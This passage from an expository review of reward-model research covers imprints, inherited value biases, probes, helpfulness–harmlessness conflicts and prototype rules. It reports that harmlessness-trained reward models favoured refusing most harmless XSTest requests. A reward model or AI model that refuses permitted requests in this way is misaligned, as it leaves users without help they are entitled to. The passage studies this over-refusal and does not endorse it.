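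Revel and colleagues call a feature's coefficient its imprint. Harmlessness had an imprint of −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, while eloquence had imprints of 1.40 and 0.81. Training on HH-RLHF therefore moved the scores towards the intended value. But an imprint is an average, so it can hide failures in boundary cases. If harmlessness added 2.5 points in nine pairs out of ten and subtracted 1.6 in the tenth, the average would still be 2.09.

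Alignment resistance is the share of pairs in which a reward model gives the higher score to the answer people rejected. It was 26% for the second model, even though it had trained on HH-RLHF. The table compares the two models' rankings and shows how often GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured the same answer as the human annotator.

| First model → second model | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotator |
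|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong → right | 26% | 74% |
| Wrong → wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right → wrong | 8% | 47% |

In 73% of all pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured neither answer, so the last column must describe only the remaining pairs. When both reward models disagreed with the annotator, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too. Revel and colleagues suggest that the language model and the reward model share an interpretation of the two values that sometimes differs from the annotators'. Careless human labels or a bias common to both networks would produce the same result. When the researchers read some of the pairs, they often couldn't tell the two answers apart.

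Regression shows only which features accompany high scores, so the researchers also had a language model change the tone of a random 1% of the pairs. Agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features examined, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 12–13% when the preferred answer became less positive or the rejected one more positive. The effect is small, but it is better evidence than the original coefficient that tone influences the score. Both results depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, some of which changed when the researchers tried other labelling models.

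The same kind of sum can serve as the reward. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 scoring criteria. They had language models score answers on 89 of these criteria and rank the answers, then fitted the weights to the rankings. Next, they changed the weights on liberal and conservative argument, selected the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and fine-tuned models on those answers. The models' political lean shifted as intended, including on topics held out of the training data.

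This experiment tests how a policy generalises, not whether the reward gives the right verdict in borderline cases. A developer can still inspect one part of the boundary, which is the weight the reward gives to helpfulness relative to harm. In the case of the locked-out tenant, that ratio largely determines the verdict. The remaining uncertainty is whether the language models that score each criterion will classify an answer about opening her door as facilitating a crime.

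### Values inherited from the language model

If the preference data don't settle a case, the reward model's score may depend on the language model it was built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) on ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma models and the others on Meta's Llama models. They had each reward model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

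They then compared the rankings of words from lists that psychologists had compiled. One list contains words about agency (individual achievement), such as "success" and "skills", and words about communion (relationships), such as "love" and "friends". The researchers used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

When ranking answers for the best thing, Llama-based models placed agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as it should if the rankings reflect values. The differences were a little over 0.4 standard deviations. Both groups favoured communion words over agency words in their top answers, but Gemma-based models did so more strongly. The ten answers they scored highest included, on average, five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama-based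 models.

A second word list covered five moral concerns. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as the best thing and lower as the worst, which again looks like a difference in values. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, however, the group that ranked the words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst, so it may simply favour those words.

The difference between agency and communion already existed in the language models. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to the words, both before and after their developers had trained them to follow instructions. To compare more models, the researchers calculated

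$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

for each word, where $p$ and $q$ are its probabilities under a Gemma and a Llama model. The first factor stops words that neither model would use from dominating the comparison. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the two smaller language models on identical preference pairs with identical settings. In a run on about 77,000 pairs, the difference between the reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, the difference was smaller with larger datasets, and about 100,000 pairs or more seemed necessary to offset it.

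Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion more strongly than those built on Gemma, and they still differed from both other groups after training on 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from other developers, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, differed strikingly even after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had added a penalty that preserves the network's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its original leanings. ANCHOR similarly keeps a reward model close to its original representation, so it could have the same side effect.

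"What is the greatest thing ever?" is a contested case because no one-word answer is plainly correct, and ordinary preference pairs about recipes or computer code provide little guidance on it. The base model can therefore determine which answer the reward model scores highest. Scores vary between random seeds in no consistent direction, but they differ consistently between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. Retraining repeatedly from one base model would not reveal this difference.

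If two developers train reward models on the same preference pairs but start from different base models, one reward model might favour helping the father read his daughter's messages and the other might favour refusing. Each might keep its preference after every retraining. Nobody has shown that this happens. Preferences between single words may not predict preferences between page-long answers, although earlier work by the same group found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. A direct test would train reward models from several base models on the same data and compare their score margins on boundary pairs.

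### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a frozen network. If a probe can separate harmful answers from harmless ones using the internal state $h$, then $h$ contains information about harm. The reward model's score may not use that information, though, because the score is $w \cdot h$, while the probe calculates $v \cdot h$ with its own weights $v$.

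Suppose $h$ contains two numbers, one for harm and one for alarming wording, and the reward model's weights are $w = (0, -4)$. A probe with $v = (1, 0)$ detects harm perfectly, although the score does not depend on harm. This reward model gives the correct answer about drain cleaner a probability of 0.02. To find out whether the score depends on harm, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the score changes. Increasing $h$ by one unit in the probe's direction changes the score by $w \cdot v$, which is zero here.

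In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained probes for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The easy version of their test has two labels for each dimension, and the hard version has three, such as "harmful", "minorly harmful" and "harmless".

One baseline, a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged 75.2% on the easy version and 62.0% on the hard one. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, another reward model from the same family, averaged 79.6% and 67.0%. Its largest lead on the easy version was in harmlessness (90.9% compared with 80.4%). Both models had learned from preference data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the information the probes detected was already in the original language model. The averages are also less informative than they look because five quite different reward models scored exactly 90.9%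 on the easy test of complexity, as they would if their probes always chose the more common label.

To test whether stronger representations go with better performance, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, one for each combination of two base models and five amounts of preference data. They used each reward model to train the same policy with reinforcement learning. For every dimension, probe accuracy on the hard version correlated at above 0.8 with the trained policy's win rate against the original.

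This is strong evidence that probe accuracy can predict the policy within one family of reward models. It doesn't show that better representations improved the policy, because more data or a larger base model could have improved both. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predicted little about trained policies when the reward models differed in more ways, and such a group would also be a harder test for probes.

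### Helpfulness and harmlessness in the same network

For *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data or both. They started from six small language models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and used three random seeds for each. These are the average percentages of test items that the models got right:

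| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmful requests | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, harmless requests | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| Dangerous requests | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| Offensive requests | 18.7 | 99.0 | 87.0 |

Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise that models trained on both values often did worse than the specialised ones. That comparison is misleading on XSTest, because each specialised model did well on one half by nearly always favouring the same kind of answer. Averaged over the two halves, the specialised models were right 51–52% of the time, compared with 75% for the models trained on both. The drop on dangerous requests is more serious, because the models trained on both usually preferred an answer that should have scored lower.

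The researchers then selected the 10% of neurons (individual units in the network) in each model with the highest average activation on that model's own training data. About 50% of the neurons selected in either specialised model were selected in both, compared with 30% for neurons chosen at random with the same number in each layer. But a neuron that is highly active on nearly any text would be selected in both models, so a better baseline would include neurons selected on unrelated text.

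Switching off the selected neurons in the harmlessness-only models reduced their accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that these neurons support one value and suppress the other. A simpler possible explanation is that the models moved closer to guessing, because switching off important neurons also pushed the scores towards zero and made them less distinct. On XSTest, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on harmful requests and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on harmless ones, so both moved towards 50%.

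In the models trained on both values, switching off the shared neurons reduced accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off neurons that appeared on only one list changed accuracy by about a point or less. The shared neurons therefore affect the score, but this result doesn't show exactly what they represent.

To test whether these neurons carry conflicting information, the researchers copied their activations from each specialised model into the mixed one. They scored a task +1 if both copies changed the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction and −1 if the directions were opposite. The average for harmlessness tasks was −0.5, compared with 0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. Helpfulness tasks showed almost no effect (−0.04 compared with 0.09), so the evidence for a conflict comes almost entirely from the harmlessness tasks.

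A larger network might have room to separate the two values. In the SmolLM2 family, models trained on both had lower validation accuracy than the average of the specialised models, by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. GPT-2 models showed no such trend. Many current reward models have 8 billion parameters or more, so the conflict may be weaker in them or take a different form.

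### Learners with human-like similarity judgements

Sotala proposed giving machines human-like ways of forming concepts. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested a related idea with simple learners. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", and asked people to rate how moral each action was and how similar the actions were.

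Each learner received a table of similarities between actions, produced by one of 20 language models. Over 1,000 rounds, it chose from a set of 25 actions and received feedback based on the human ratings. It then chose among the other 25 actions without feedback. Learners whose tables matched people's more closely made better choices in both stages and took fewer immoral actions.

The learners predict the value of a new action from its similarity to actions they already know. In a simplified case with two known actions, the prediction is

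$$\hat{y} = \frac{c_g\,(y_1 + y_2)}{1 + c_p},$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the known values, $c_g$ is the new action's similarity to each known action, and $c_p$ is the similarity between the known actions. Suppose stealing a bicycle has a value of −3 and stealing a wallet −2, with $c_p = 0.5$. If taking a parcel from a doorstep has a similarity of 0.6 to both, its predicted value is −2.

A learner that wrongly sets the parcel's similarity at 0.1 predicts −0.33, which makes the theft look almost harmless. If it makes an equally large mistake about the two known actions and sets $c_p$ to 0, it predicts −3, which is a smaller error. In the experiment, too, mistakes about similarities between old and new actions did more damage than mistakes about similarities among the old ones. This suggests that a reward model must both represent the training answers well and place an unfamiliar answer near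 the right ones.

The result held for ten kinds of judgement, including honesty and fairness, except that human-like similarities gave no significant advantage when learners had to predict how difficult new actions were. This may be because difficulty depends more on the person.

As a control, Wynn and colleagues rewarded learners for the number of characters in an action's description. Similarities based on length helped with this task but not with learning human values. Human similarities were not the best choice for the length task, so they are not better for every kind of learning. But people may rate two actions as similar partly because both seem wrong, in which case their ratings already contain some of the moral judgement the learner is supposed to acquire.

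The learners kept their similarities fixed and saw only 50 actions, whereas reward training can change a network's whole representation. The researchers also gave the task directly to nine large language models. Among these models, human-like similarities had a correlation of only 0.1 with average reward, probably because most of the models did so well that there was little variation in reward to explain.

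### Whether reward models contain prototypes

None of these studies shows that reward models judge by prototypes. The learners in Wynn and colleagues' experiment compare a new action with individual known actions, which is closer to exemplar theory. Huo and colleagues come closest to the prototype account. They grouped a reward model's internal states into clusters for each dimension and treated each cluster's centre as a prototype. If an answer lies close to the harmlessness centres, they infer that its score relies on harmlessness.

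That inference has the same gap as one drawn from a successful probe. The distances measure what an answer resembles inside the network, but they don't show how the final layer uses that resemblance. A question about making a pipe bomb lay close to the harmlessness centres, but it might lie there because of its subject, even in a model whose score didn't depend on harm.

Internal representations may still be useful as a warning. Huo and colleagues trained a policy while discarding answers far from every centre. Its win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random, although these figures come from a single seed. The filter identifies unfamiliar answers, which the margin cannot do, but an answer halfway between the harmful and harmless centres could be close enough to both to pass.

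A proper test of whether a reward model uses a prototype rule could build on the earlier proposal to replace the final layer's weights with the difference between the average representations of preferred and rejected responses. Many rules rank typical pairs correctly, so the test needs pairs that a prototype rule and the alternatives would rank differently.

One rival to the prototype rule is a linear discriminant, a classifier that gives less weight to features that vary a lot. Suppose the average preferred and rejected answers differ by one unit in both harm and wording, but within each group wording has nine times the variance of harm. The prototype rule then has weights proportional to $(1, 1)$, and the discriminant has weights proportional to $(1, 1/9)$. Both correctly rank a typical pair that differs by $(1, 1)$. On a boundary pair that differs by $(1, -2)$, the prototype rule has a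 margin of −1 and the discriminant has a margin of 0.78, so only the discriminant ranks the pair correctly. If the reward model made the same errors as the prototype rule on many such pairs, that would be evidence for prototypes. An exemplar rule should be a third candidate.

Retraining with different seeds or samples of the data would provide a further check, because the resulting models have different averages. If reward models rely on prototypes, the shift in these averages should predict how much each boundary pair's margin changes between models.
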